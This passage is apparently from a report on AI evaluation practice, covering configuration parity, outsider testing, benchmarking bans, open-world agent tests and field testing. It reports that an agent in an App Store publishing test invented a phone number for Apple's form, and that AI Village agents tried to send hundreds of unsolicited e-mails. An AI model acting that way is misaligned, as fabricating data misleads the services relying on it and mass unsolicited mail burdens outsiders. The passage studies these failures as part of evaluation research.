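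A supplier whose customers all have different configurations can test a random sample of them. With 2,000 business customers, for example, it could choose 30 at random and run the same tasks in each one's configuration. If the score falls by no more than 5 points for all 30, the supplier can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of its customers have a larger loss. This assumes that each run is large enough to measure a 5-point loss reliably, which might take well over 1,000 tasks per customer.

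A company may not want to publish its prompt because competitors could copy it, or its classifier's settings because attackers could use them. It can still publish a hash of the complete configuration record, with random text added before hashing so that nobody can guess the contents and check the guess. An auditor who sees the record in confidence can later use the hash to confirm that the company hasn't altered it, but still has to check that the record describes the live system.

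Without such access, an outside evaluator can more easily find evidence against a published score than for it. Suppose a company advertises a score of 68%, and an outsider sends the same 500 tasks through the public service and gets 50%. The published score doesn't describe the service the outsider received that week. If the outsider gets 67%, the service performed about as advertised on those tasks, but its configuration may still differ from the evaluated one in ways the tasks don't reveal.

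A score from one access route may not apply to another, so the outsider also has to test the route that the claim is about. In Abraham and Bucknall's sample, seven developers offer both a chatbot and an API, and none of them discloses which dated model version the chatbot uses. Microsoft's Azure, which sells OpenAI's models, switches on a content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have.

Contract terms can prevent outsiders from testing at all. Cohere, which ranked second of nine developers on Abraham and Bucknall's disclosure scorecard, forbids customers from using its service for benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal exemption for good-faith testing in the public interest. To qualify, evaluators might have to explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer. Regulators would have to create this exemption, so for now evaluators should read the terms before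 they start.

### Testing in the open world

A parity run leaves out changes that happen while the agent is working, such as a flight that sells out halfway through a booking. Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, and people study its logs in detail instead of relying on an average score. They may help the agent past an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing, but they must record when and why.

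Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw scaffold, to build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went to checking whether Apple had replied.

People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The logs also showed that the agent made up a phone number to fill in Apple's form, which a pass or fail result would have hidden. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, so Apple's approval was weak evidence of quality.

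An agent tested in a real environment may still be configured differently from a deployed one. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to find the limits of what an agent could do, so they gave it administrator rights and a scaffold with known security risks, which they expect would limit the scaffold's use in practice. They also told the agent that it was being evaluated and that they would count avoidable requests for help. They acknowledge that this may have encouraged it to invent the phone number. Applying such a result to a product still requires comparing the test's configuration record with the product's.

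One success is also weak evidence of reliability. Even if an agent succeeds in all ten of ten attempts, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world tests are poor at ranking models, and that they are hard to repeat because the websites involved keep changing. Readers of the logs need expertise and can still miss things. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend using these tests to supplement benchmarks, not to replace them.

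This kind of testing can also burden outsiders. In another open-world project, AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited e-mails. Kapoor and colleagues recommend trial runs and an automated monitor that watches the agent as it works. They stopped their own two trial runs before submission to avoid wasting Apple's time, and a person had to approve the app's final release.

A more modest option is field testing, NIST's (2025) term for having human testers use an application in realistic settings. The travel company could ask 30 volunteers to change real, refundable tickets through the public website while a staff member watches and can cancel any mistake. The volunteers would see live fares and use the exact deployed configuration. Thirty bookings are too few to measure a 3.6-point drop, but the company can add each new kind of failure as a task in the next parity run.
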